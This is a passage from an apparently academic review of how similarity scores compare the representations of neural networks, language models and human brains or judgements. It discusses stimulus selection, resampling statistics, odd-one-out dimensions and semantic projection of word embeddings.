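A similarity score compares two systems only on the stimuli a researcher chose. The pixel-reading network of Dujmović and colleagues matched a normal network on altered photographs but not on unaltered ones. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that a score's invariances describe what it ignores once the table of distances exists. The researcher has already chosen the stimuli by then, so a better formula cannot correct a poor selection.

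### Agreement between and within categories

A broad stimulus set contains very different things, such as animals and tools, while a narrow one might contain only breeds of dog. In a broad set, the largest distances are usually between categories, so two systems can get a high similarity score just because both separate the categories.

Suppose that two systems, P and Q, represent three animals and three tools at these distances:

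| Pair | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 2 | 4 |
| Dog–cat | 3 | 3 |
| Wolf–cat | 4 | 2 |
| Hammer–saw | 2 | 4 |
| Hammer–drill | 3 | 3 |
| Saw–drill | 4 | 2 |
| Any animal and any tool (nine pairs) | 10 | 10 |

Over all 15 pairs, the RSA score is 0.96 with Pearson's correlation and 0.85 with Spearman's. On the animals alone or the tools alone, it is −1 with either correlation. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in system P and the cat in system Q. All of these scores are correct, but the high ones are evidence only that both systems separate animals from tools.

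The imbalance grows with the number of categories. Eight categories of ten pictures each make 3,160 pairs, and only 360 of them (11%) contain two pictures from the same category.

A researcher can measure agreement between categories separately from agreement within them. The between-category score compares the distances among category averages, and the within-category score uses only pairs of items from the same category. Computing the within-category score for each category and then averaging is safer than pooling the pairs. If both systems place all faces close together and spread tools widely, the pooled distances will correlate even if the systems disagree about which faces are alike.

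Within-category scores also need their own noise ceilings. Suppose the noise in the human distances has a variance of 1, and the true distances have a variance of 9 over a broad set of stimuli but only 1 among dogs. A perfect model would then correlate with the human data at 0.95 (the square root of 9/10) on the broad set and at 0.71 (the square root of 1/2) among dogs. A lower score within a category therefore does not always mean worse agreement.

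### Real objects and artificial shapes

*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) tested whether the match between image networks and human visual cortex depends on the images. It used brain scans from three experiments, with six, ten and six participants, who saw objects from up to eight categories: bodies, cars, cats, chairs, elephants, faces, houses and scissors. Some pictures were unaltered, and others kept only their coarse or only their fine detail. In the third experiment, participants also saw nine kinds of artificial 3D shape.

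Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam averaged the responses to ten examples of each category, then used RSA to compare six visual areas with the layers of 14 networks. They divided each score by the lower estimate of the noise ceiling and squared the result to get the share of explainable variance that the layer accounted for. A network "fully captured" an area if its best layer's share was not significantly below 1.

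For both real objects and the filtered pictures, several networks fully captured the early visual areas. No network fully captured the two later areas, which process whole objects, and the best reached about 60%. For the artificial shapes, no network fully captured even the first two visual areas. VGG16, which had fully captured them for real objects, matched both significantly less well on the shapes.

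A weaker correspondence did carry over to the shapes. For these images, early layers matched early visual areas best and later layers matched later areas best in eight of the 14 networks. Eight networks also showed this order for the real objects in the same experiment. Changing the images therefore undermined the claim that the networks fully capture early vision, but not the claim that networks and brains process images in a roughly similar order.

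The later brain areas and the networks agreed on broad categories but disagreed within them. Both separated animate from inanimate things, but faces and bodies were far apart in the brain and next to each other in the networks' late layers. Networks rarely see headless bodies in training, which could explain the difference. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam reply that people rarely see them either, and that two systems with similar representations should respond similarly to unfamiliar images too.

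The verdict "fully captured" is weaker than it sounds, because with six participants a real shortfall could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The drop on artificial shapes is better evidence, because it comes from testing the same networks and people on both sets of stimuli. All the networks date from 2021 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

### Does similarity carry over from one dataset to another?

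Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared networks only with each other. They asked whether two networks that are more alike than most on one collection of images are also more alike than most on another. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, which included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from one dataset with those from another.

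The correlation between model pairs' similarity scores on one dataset and their scores on another averaged 0.756 across all pairs of datasets. The order of the model pairs on one dataset therefore predicts their order on another fairly well, but more than 40% of the variation in the second dataset's scores remains unexplained. The scores themselves also shifted between datasets, most of all for model pairs with middling similarity. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", which describes the scores better than their order.

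Results from some pairs of datasets agreed much less than average. Aircraft and medical images gave results unlike those from almost every other dataset, probably because they look so different from the other images. But results from ImageNet also agreed relatively poorly with those from the two CIFAR datasets, although all three show everyday things.

The models' training mattered too. Results were most consistent for models that had learned from images without labels, and least consistent when models trained on labelled images were compared with models trained on images and text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so its representations change more when a dataset lacks those categories. However, training method and training data overlapped in their sample. For example, only the models trained on images and text had used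 the largest collections.

The stimuli also affected what a low score implied. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, models with dissimilar representations usually differed in accuracy. On ImageNet, many pairs of models had dissimilar representations even though both models were accurate. Ciernik and colleagues think that varied photographs contain more contextual cues, so models can succeed in different ways. A low score on a varied set of images is therefore weak evidence that one model lacks an ability the other has.

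### Which vowels to compare

In most of these comparisons, nobody knows how the items ought to be arranged, so when a new selection changes the result, a researcher can't tell which result is right. Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem by using vowels. Each vowel has two main vocal tract resonances, called formants, which reflect how high and how far back the tongue is and can be extracted from a recording with standard signal processing. The distances between vowels on these two measurements gave a reference that was independent of the models being compared.

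They used recordings of fifteen languages, from Spanish, with five vowels, to English, with 28. Their 27 representations included speech models, audio compression systems, simple spectral features (how much energy a sound has at each pitch), untrained networks and an image model that received sounds as pictures. For each vowel, they averaged each system's responses to many recordings. They used RSA to compare the distances among these averages with the reference. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral features, 0.50 for untrained networks and 0.33 for the image model.

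Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much a trained speech model's advantage over simple spectral features depends on the choice of vowels. They drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes. For each set, they subtracted the score of one type of spectral feature from that of HuBERT, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings.

| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets |
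|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

If two researchers each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported between the speech model and the spectral features would differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were both trying to measure was only 0.0545. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral features would score higher than the speech model in about a third of the sets.

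The number of vowels affects how far a single result can be trusted, although Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that only the choice of vowels matters. Their conclusion holds for the average gap, which hardly changes from five vowels to 28. But the standard deviation falls as the sets get larger, and a researcher normally has only one set, so a small set is much more likely to mislead than a large one. Part of the fall is automatic, because any two sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share at least 12. Five vowels also give only ten distances, which is very few for a correlation.

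Random sets might be less sensible than those a phonetician would choose, so Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages. With five vowels, this lowered the standard deviation from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average gap. Four statistics describing how well a set covered the range of vowels accounted for only 10% of the variation in the gap. So a researcher can't ensure a reliable result just by checking that a set is varied.

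The result depends on how researchers group the stimuli as well as which ones they select. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader ones, every system's score rose, but the six weakest gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. The gap between a strong speech model and its untrained copies fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Researchers make a similar choice when they average all pictures of dogs into one item, as Mehta and Bonner did with THINGS.

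The result also depended on which recordings were included. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the spectral features scored 0.047 higher than the speech model with no minimum duration, but only 0.002 higher when vowels had to last at least 100 milliseconds.

Rankings were more stable than gaps. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked languages by their typical score and, separately, by the size of the gap between a speech model and spectral features. For each choice, the next table gives the rank correlation between the orders that two versions of it produced.

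| What changed | Ranking of models | Languages by score | Languages by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration (none or 100 ms) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Distance formula for the reference | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Which 14 English vowels | 0.93 | – | – |
| Which five English vowels | 0.54 | – | – |

They conclude that comparisons between models are robust to these choices and comparisons between languages are not. But the ranking of models broke down with only five vowels, and some of its stability came from the very weak systems at the bottom. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the last two correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.31. The result for languages is based on only fifteen languages, so the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation between the language rankings under the two distance formulas runs from −0.14 to 0.81. This evidence makes it unsafe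 to claim that a model represents one language better than another, but it doesn't prove that the order is arbitrary.

The selection experiment used only English, because no other language in the sample had enough vowels. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for pictures or words. Still, if the choice of items can outweigh a real difference where the correct arrangement is known, it could also do so for concepts such as animals, where there is no agreed arrangement to check against.

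### New people and new stimuli

Researchers often test whether one model matches the brain better than another by computing the difference between the two models' scores for each participant and running a t-test. A significant result suggests that the difference would recur in new people who saw the same pictures. It does not support conclusions about new pictures, because the test ignores how much the difference varies between sets of pictures.

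*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* recommends resampling the stimuli as well as the people. The researcher draws 100 pictures with replacement from the 100 tested, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recomputes the score, leaving out the distance between a picture and its duplicate, and repeats the whole procedure many times. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the particular pictures. An ordinary standard error over pairs would be wrong because the pairs aren't independent, since each picture contributes to 99 distances.

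Resampling people and pictures together overestimates the uncertainty. As Schütt and colleagues show in that paper, the variance then includes measurement noise three times, once through the people, once through the pictures and once through their combination. They correct for this by also resampling each factor separately:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from pictures) − variance from both together

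Suppose that differences between people contribute 1 unit of variance, differences between pictures 4 and noise 2, where a unit is 0.0001. Resampling people gives 1 + 2 = 3 units, and resampling pictures gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both counts the noise three times, which gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7 units, which equals the true total of 1 + 4 + 2. If one model scores 0.04 higher than another, the difference is 2.3 standard errors when only people vary, which would usually count as significant, but only 1.5 when pictures vary too.

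Schütt and colleagues checked the method on simulated data from known networks and on real recordings from mice and people. For the real recordings, they treated the full data set as the population and tested whether conclusions from part of it held for the whole.

Resampling the stimuli supports conclusions only about the population they were randomly drawn from. Resampling Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's eight object categories would never produce an artificial shape, so it could not have predicted the networks' failure on such shapes. Resampling photographs of dogs on lawns gives no information about dogs indoors. If a researcher picked the stimuli by hand, it may be unclear what population they represent.

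### Are natural images the right population?

One could argue that using a large random sample of natural photographs would remove most of these difficulties. People and image networks both deal with natural scenes, so agreement on those scenes would be what matters, not failures on artificial shapes or odd selections of images.

This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how the brain responds to ordinary photographs. But a collection of photographs isn't a random sample of what people see, because photographers choose what to photograph and compilers choose which pictures to keep. The disagreement between ImageNet and CIFAR also shows that the result can depend on which set of "everyday images" is used.

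Showing that two systems share a concept takes more than agreement on ordinary cases. Two systems that rely on different features of dogs may diverge only on cases that are rare in photographs, such as a shaved dog, and a random sample will contain too few of these to affect the score.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also argue for artificial stimuli on the grounds that the same brain circuits process real and artificial objects, and that simple shapes have taught vision scientists much about those circuits. A network that models the circuits correctly should therefore match the brain on both kinds of object. This is persuasive for models of vision, but the artificial shapes are less relevant to shared concepts. The participants had no prior category for the shapes, so a mismatch on them is little evidence that the network and the brain represent dogs differently.

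### What researchers should report

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing the categories one by one and stating the rule for including items, because no summary of a stimulus set predicted its effect well. They also recommend varying that rule to see whether the conclusion changes.

Researchers should also choose the stimuli before they compute any scores. If the gaps for sets of five vowels were normally distributed, a researcher who tried ten sets and reported the largest gap would on average report about 0.28, five times the true average. Announcing the selection in advance prevents this, but it doesn't improve a narrow or confounded set. It therefore helps to test several different kinds of stimuli, such as photographs, drawings and pictures without backgrounds, and to report the score for each set separately, because an average could hide a failure on one of them.

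Similarity scores should be computed on stimuli as specific as the claim they are used to support. A study of whether a network shares the concept DOG could report one score for animals and vehicles together, another for animals alone, and a third for dogs and their closest lookalikes, each with its own noise ceiling and number of items. If only the first score is high, the study supports a claim only about the distinction between animals and vehicles, even if many of the pictures show dogs.

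## Do networks judge similarity as people do, and on the same grounds?

Similarity judgements are more direct evidence about concepts than brain recordings are, because a person or a model has to use its representations to make a judgement. Some of the best evidence for shared concepts comes from studies in which researchers gave people and networks the same choices, then worked out which properties the choices depended on.

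### From choices to dimensions

In the odd-one-out task, random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the noise ceiling at about 67%, based on 25 human answers to each of 1,000 triplets from the THINGS collection.

The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

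To find the properties behind such choices, researchers give every object a weight on each of several dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their weights. The choice formula from Avitan and Golan's test, with T equal to 1, then gives the probability that people will pick each object, which is higher the more similar the other two are. Suppose that the weights are:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
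|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and neither has anything in common with the table, so the formula predicts that people will pick the table 69% of the time. If wine replaces the table, the milk and the wine have a similarity of 1 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.75, and the tomato becomes the most likely choice, at 70%.

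With real data, researchers start by giving each object random weights on about 100 dimensions, then adjust the weights to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. They don't allow negative weights, and a penalty on the total pushes most weights to zero, so each object ends up with a few properties in varying degrees. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights. The 66 human dimensions for THINGS include "animal-related", "red" and "round".

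The choices alone do not determine these dimensions, because rotating the dimensions would leave every predicted choice unchanged but might mix redness and being an animal in a single dimension. The named dimensions depend on assuming that objects have few properties and no negative amounts of them. They also partly reflect the particular pictures used. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that the embedding covers only one picture of each object, so it may count apples as red although some are green.

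### Language models on the same triplets

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged, then fitted dimensions to each model's choices. ChatGPT received the objects' names and descriptions, and Gemini received the pictures.

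| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own held-out choices that its dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score on those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions per object needed for 95–99% of the predictive performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

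The first two rows show that each system's choices follow a regular pattern, but not that the models' patterns resemble people's. The held-out triplets also test only new combinations of objects that the dimensions already cover. The third row is better evidence because a simple classifier could recover most of the 18 categories from the dimensions, although nobody had given the models those categories. Guessing would be right only about 10% of the time.

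Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human set had 66, so the equal number is not evidence of similarity. The match between individual dimensions is more informative, but the threshold of 0.4 is low, since dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues count 38 dimensions as shared by all three systems using a threshold of 0.2, which means 4% shared variance.

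Unlike a single score, named dimensions indicate where the systems differ. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things that had no clear counterpart in the models. The models had separate dimensions for things like vegetables and frozen treats, which people tend to group more broadly as food. On some triplets, people chose by a colour such as red, while ChatGPT chose by a property such as being protective.

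GPT-4o, a newer model, did not always agree closely with people either. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, it matched human choices about materials on 47% of triplets, well above the 33% expected from guessing. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with one another.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain recordings from four people who had seen photographs of natural scenes. Neither the models nor the people in the odd-one-out task had judged these photographs, so the researchers predicted each photograph's dimensions from CLIP's features. In RSA across the brain, Gemini's dimensions matched the recordings about 85% as well as the human ones did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well.

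ChatGPT's brain score shows that the part of CLIP's information that best predicts ChatGPT's choices also resembles brain activity. The score does not directly compare ChatGPT's representations with the brain's, because ChatGPT never processed the photographs. Gemini's dimensions were a better match than CLIP's own for brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, so CLIP doesn't explain the whole result.

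### Visual and semantic grounds

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied a related method, *VICE* (2022), to the image network VGG-16. They used 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects and sampled 20 million triplets. For each triplet, they multiplied the network's activations for each pair of pictures, took the pair with the highest product as the most similar, and counted the remaining picture as the network's odd one out. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

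The RSA score between the network and people was 0.55. To find out what this similarity was based on, two experts labelled every dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as being food, while more of the network's dimensions were visual (such as being round or green) or mixed. Four other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people, though CLIP's bias was smaller.

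Du and colleagues found the opposite for language models, which had more semantic dimensions than people. Human judgements therefore seem to lie between those of image networks and language models. The two studies used different raters, so this comparison is rough.

Mahner and colleagues checked the network's dimensions by changing the colour, shape or background of objects in the pictures. The relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected from their labels. They also generated new pictures to maximise a particular dimension, and these generally fitted its label.

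However, a comparison with people showed that network and human dimensions with similar names could cover different things. The network's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages and mesh. Correlations with human dimensions reached 0.80 for the best-matched dimensions but were much lower for others. So a network's dimension can have a sensible name and respond sensibly to interventions without picking out the same objects as the human dimension it resembles.

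To find what each choice was based on, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from each embedding and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. For example, a network might group two red fruits by colour, while people group them as food.

This is a strong reason not to infer that networks and people judge similarity on the same grounds just because they make the same choices. But the researchers removed dimensions from their fitted model of the choices, not from the network or a brain, so the result depends on those dimensions being the right ones. People might also rely more on visual properties if they were asked to compare how the pictures look.

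### Does one structure recur across tasks?

Someone who knows what snakes are should treat them as more like lizards than hammers, whether listing their features or rating their similarity. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this kind of consistency with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

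- list the features of each thing, then check which features apply to which things;
- choose which of two things is more similar in meaning to a third, where guessing would be right half the time;
- rate the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

They turned the answers to each task into an arrangement of the 30 things, then measured how much of the variation in one arrangement's distances was accounted for by another's. For people, the figure was 96% between feature lists and choices, 84% between feature lists and ratings, and 72% between choices and ratings. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from people in the United States, so the agreement held across languages.

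The main language model was GPT-3, from 2020. The table gives the percentage of variation in the human distances that GPT-3's answers accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's feature lists accounted for 72% of the variation in its own choices, so they were closer to people's feature lists than to the model's other answers. Its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either its feature lists or its choices. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may lack a stable conceptual core. They also tested two versions of FLAN, an openly available Google model, on the choice and rating tasks. Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought them closer to people, but made only some of them more consistent.

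The evidence against GPT-3 comes mainly from the ratings, since the 72% agreement between its feature lists and choices equals the lowest figure for people. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale, which would be weak evidence about what it represented. The human consistency may also be less impressive than it looks, because two arrangements can agree well just by separating tools from reptiles. The human choices and ratings showed little structure within either group.

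The conclusion therefore shouldn't be extended to current models without repeating the test. Du and colleagues made a related comparison in two newer models, between similarities from a model's answers and similarities from its internal features. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which processes both images and text. Qwen2-VL's answers matched people much better than its features did (0.70 against 0.42). But those features came only from the part of the model that processes images, so the gap may reflect what the rest of the model adds, not an inconsistency.

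*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also found that people's similarity judgements were consistent, with much the same structure in vision and in language. Models based on language models accounted for that structure best.

Consistency across tasks is a stricter test than a high score on one task, because a system could match people's choices by using a pattern that helps only with that task. A shared concept should also affect which features the system lists and which other judgements it makes.

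### Training networks on human choices

Researchers can also test whether human-like similarity matters by training networks towards it and seeing what else changes. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with SigLIP, a network trained on images and text. SigLIP matched 44% of human choices on THINGS. Fitting a linear transformation of its features to the human choices raised the match to 62%, close to the human limit of about 67%. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, this kind of fitting made it hard to identify the right model, so the 62% does not show that SigLIP organised objects as people do before the fitting.

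They then used the transformed network as a teacher, training other networks to reproduce its judgements of 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs, including its uncertainty about each triplet. To test the results, they collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The next table gives the range of accuracy across networks.

| Objects in the triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
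|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The networks' scores could exceed the rate at which people agreed with each other because the test compared the networks with the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's.

Before the training, the networks did worst at deciding which two of three different categories belonged together. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them near other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, successors of the model in Du and colleagues' study. Both did about as well as the better image networks had before the training, or slightly better,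 but clearly worse than the trained networks.

Training also brought the networks' uncertainty about triplets closer to people's. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before this training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The training used estimates of human uncertainty but not response times, so this is some evidence that the match extends beyond the choices.

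The training helped with tasks other than judging similarity. When networks had to learn categories from a single labelled example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The networks also did better when the test pictures showed subtypes of a category that were absent from the training pictures, such as other breeds of dog. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

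These improvements are good evidence that organising objects more as people do can help a network apply categories to new cases. The researchers trained the networks to agree with people, so the improvements are not evidence that ordinary networks acquire human concepts on their own. The low scores before this training suggest that ordinary image networks often lack the broad groupings that people use.

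The triplets with two objects from one class and one from another come closest to testing where a category ends. Several networks matched people on these without training on human similarity judgements, though they had learned from labels or captions that people wrote. But these triplets use ordinary photographs of recognisable classes, so they don't test unusual cases such as the shaved dog or the stuffed toy.

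## Can people's ratings of meaning be read out of word and sentence embeddings?

Researchers name the dimensions behind odd-one-out choices only after looking at the objects with the highest weights. They can also start with a named property, such as size or danger, and test whether a model's embeddings predict people's ratings of it. The two main methods are semantic projection, which finds the property's direction from words such as "small" and "large", and regression, which learns the direction from human ratings.

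### Projecting words onto a scale

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, point out that people compare things in more specific ways than a single distance can capture. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. Semantic projection separates the two comparisons. For size, it works as follows:

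1. Average the embeddings of "large", "big" and "huge", and separately those of "small", "little" and "tiny".
2. Subtract the "small" average from the "large" average, which gives a direction for size.
3. Take the inner product of each object's embedding with this direction.
4. Correlate the results with people's ratings of the objects' size.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the "small" words average (1, 1) and the "large" words (3, 2). The size direction is then (2, 1), so an animal's size projection is twice its first number plus its second. If words such as "safe" average (1, 1) and words such as "dangerous" average (2, 4), the danger direction is (1, 3).

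| Animal | Embedding | Size projection | People's size rating (0–100) | Danger projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog | (2, 0) | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| Dolphin | (3, 0) | 6 | 65 | 3 |
| Alligator | (2, 3) | 7 | 60 | 11 |
| Elephant | (4, 1) | 9 | 95 | 7 |

The size projections correlate with the ratings at 0.98 and order nine of the ten pairs of animals correctly. The dolphin and the alligator are close on size but far apart on danger. In the full embedding, however, the dolphin's nearest neighbour is the dog.

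Grand and colleagues used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector based on which words occur near it in a large collection of web text. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and danger, and about 25 people rated the items in each combination. The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47, or 0.52 after adjustment for noise in the ratings. The projections put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

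The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Noise doesn't explain the low correlations, because people generally agreed well with one another. The result for names is also less impressive than it looks, because sorting the names into two groups would be enough to give a high correlation. The list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones.

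A few extreme items could have produced some of the correlations, since texts about whales probably often contain the word "big". Grand and colleagues therefore removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so most of the correlation remained. Part of the drop occurred because people also agreed less about the remaining items.

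Both ends of the scale were necessary. Projecting onto only the "large" words or only the "small" words gave a median correlation of 0.06. Subtracting one end from the other removes what they share, such as being made up of common adjectives.

Semantic projection uses human ratings only in the final comparison, so it can't learn the property from them. But the researchers chose the words at each end of the scale by intuition. Newer embeddings did no better with this method. The median was 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, two language models whose vectors for a word depend on the sentence, compared with 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for word2vec, which have fixed vectors.

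### Learning a property from ratings

Regression works like linear predictivity, but it predicts people's ratings instead of voxel responses. Unlike projection, it can use any direction in the embedding, including one that no pair of opposite words would identify.

Many of these studies use ratings collected by Binder and colleagues, who had people rate 535 words on 65 properties, ranging from visual and auditory qualities to emotional ones. According to *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020), Binder and colleagues chose the properties through a meta-analysis and believed that all of them correspond to activity in the brain.

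Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, investigated what kinds of information word vectors take from text. In a longer analysis published in 2020, Utsumi predicted the Binder ratings with a neural network and a linear transformation. Abstract information was generally easier to predict than perceptual information, as one would expect if writers often mention whether something is good or useful but leave out how it feels to touch.

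In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to many embedding types, including GloVe, ELMo and BERT. They tested the predicted ratings by pairwise classification and by retrieval. A pairwise test typically takes two words and checks whether each word's predicted ratings are closer to its own real ratings than to the other word's. This is easy for "dog" and "hammer" and much harder for "dog" and "wolf", so a high score can come mostly from differences between categories. Retrieval is stricter because the right word must be picked out from all the others.

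Most of this evidence concerns single words, but a word's properties can depend on its sentence. For example, a fixed vector for "bank" has to blend a riverbank, which is wet, with a bank that lends money. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides human ratings of ambiguous English words in context, so researchers can test whether a model's embeddings change with the meaning. Good results on isolated words don't show that sentence embeddings carry the same properties.

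### Asking language models for ratings

Researchers can also ask a language model for the ratings directly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models nearly the same instructions that people had received. They compared the answers for about 4,400 to 5,500 words on 18 properties:

- seven that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how good, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is;
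- six for the senses, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body;
- five for movement, such as how much people experience the thing through actions of the hand or foot.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for whether something is good or bad, 0.93 for how concrete it is and 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine. The correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting something is, below those for touch (0.76) and hand and arm movements (0.66). So correlations are not always highest for abstract ratings, lower for sensory ones and lowest for motor ones.

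People agree less about some properties than about others, so Xu and colleagues also compared agreement between a model and a person with agreement between two people. The table gives the number of properties for which they found no evidence that agreement between a model and a person was lower.

| Kind of property | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
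| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RSA on the ratings gave a similar result. For the two OpenAI models, the score was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the first group of properties, and 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

All four models did worse on the senses and movement, but the title's claim that models do not recover sensorimotor features is too strong for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in 2023, so the size of the gap may differ in current models. They found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 and still had difficulty with sensory and motor properties.

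Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on properties related to vision. The strength of a property's association with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for the Google models. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 although it takes only text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. That would require models that differ only in whether they learned from images.

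Prompted ratings are also a different kind of evidence from embeddings. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how strongly they experienced a word through the body, the models responded that they had no body. The researchers then asked how strongly human beings experience it. A model could learn to answer that question well from descriptions of what people experience, or even from published tables of ratings.

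### High correlations from category alone

Differences between categories can raise these correlations, just as they can raise RSA scores on a broad stimulus set. Animals are usually larger than fruit, for instance, so a decoder (the fitted rule that turns embeddings into ratings) can predict size fairly well just by telling animals from fruit. In this example, sizes run from 0 to 10:

| Word | Size rated by people | Size predicted from the embedding |
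|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 6 |
| Cow | 8 | 6 |
| Sheep | 6 | 8 |
| Horse | 8 | 8 |
| Grape | 0 | 0 |
| Melon | 2 | 0 |
| Cherry | 0 | 2 |
| Pineapple | 2 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.90 over all eight words, but 0 within both the animals and the fruit. Giving every animal a size of 7 and every fruit a size of 1 would raise the overall correlation to 0.95, so the decoder does worse than category averages.

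Grand and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each category separately. It can still occur on a smaller scale within a category, since the animals might divide into large mammals and small insects. Even so, the study's median correlation of 0.47 is better evidence about a property than a much higher correlation over words from different categories.

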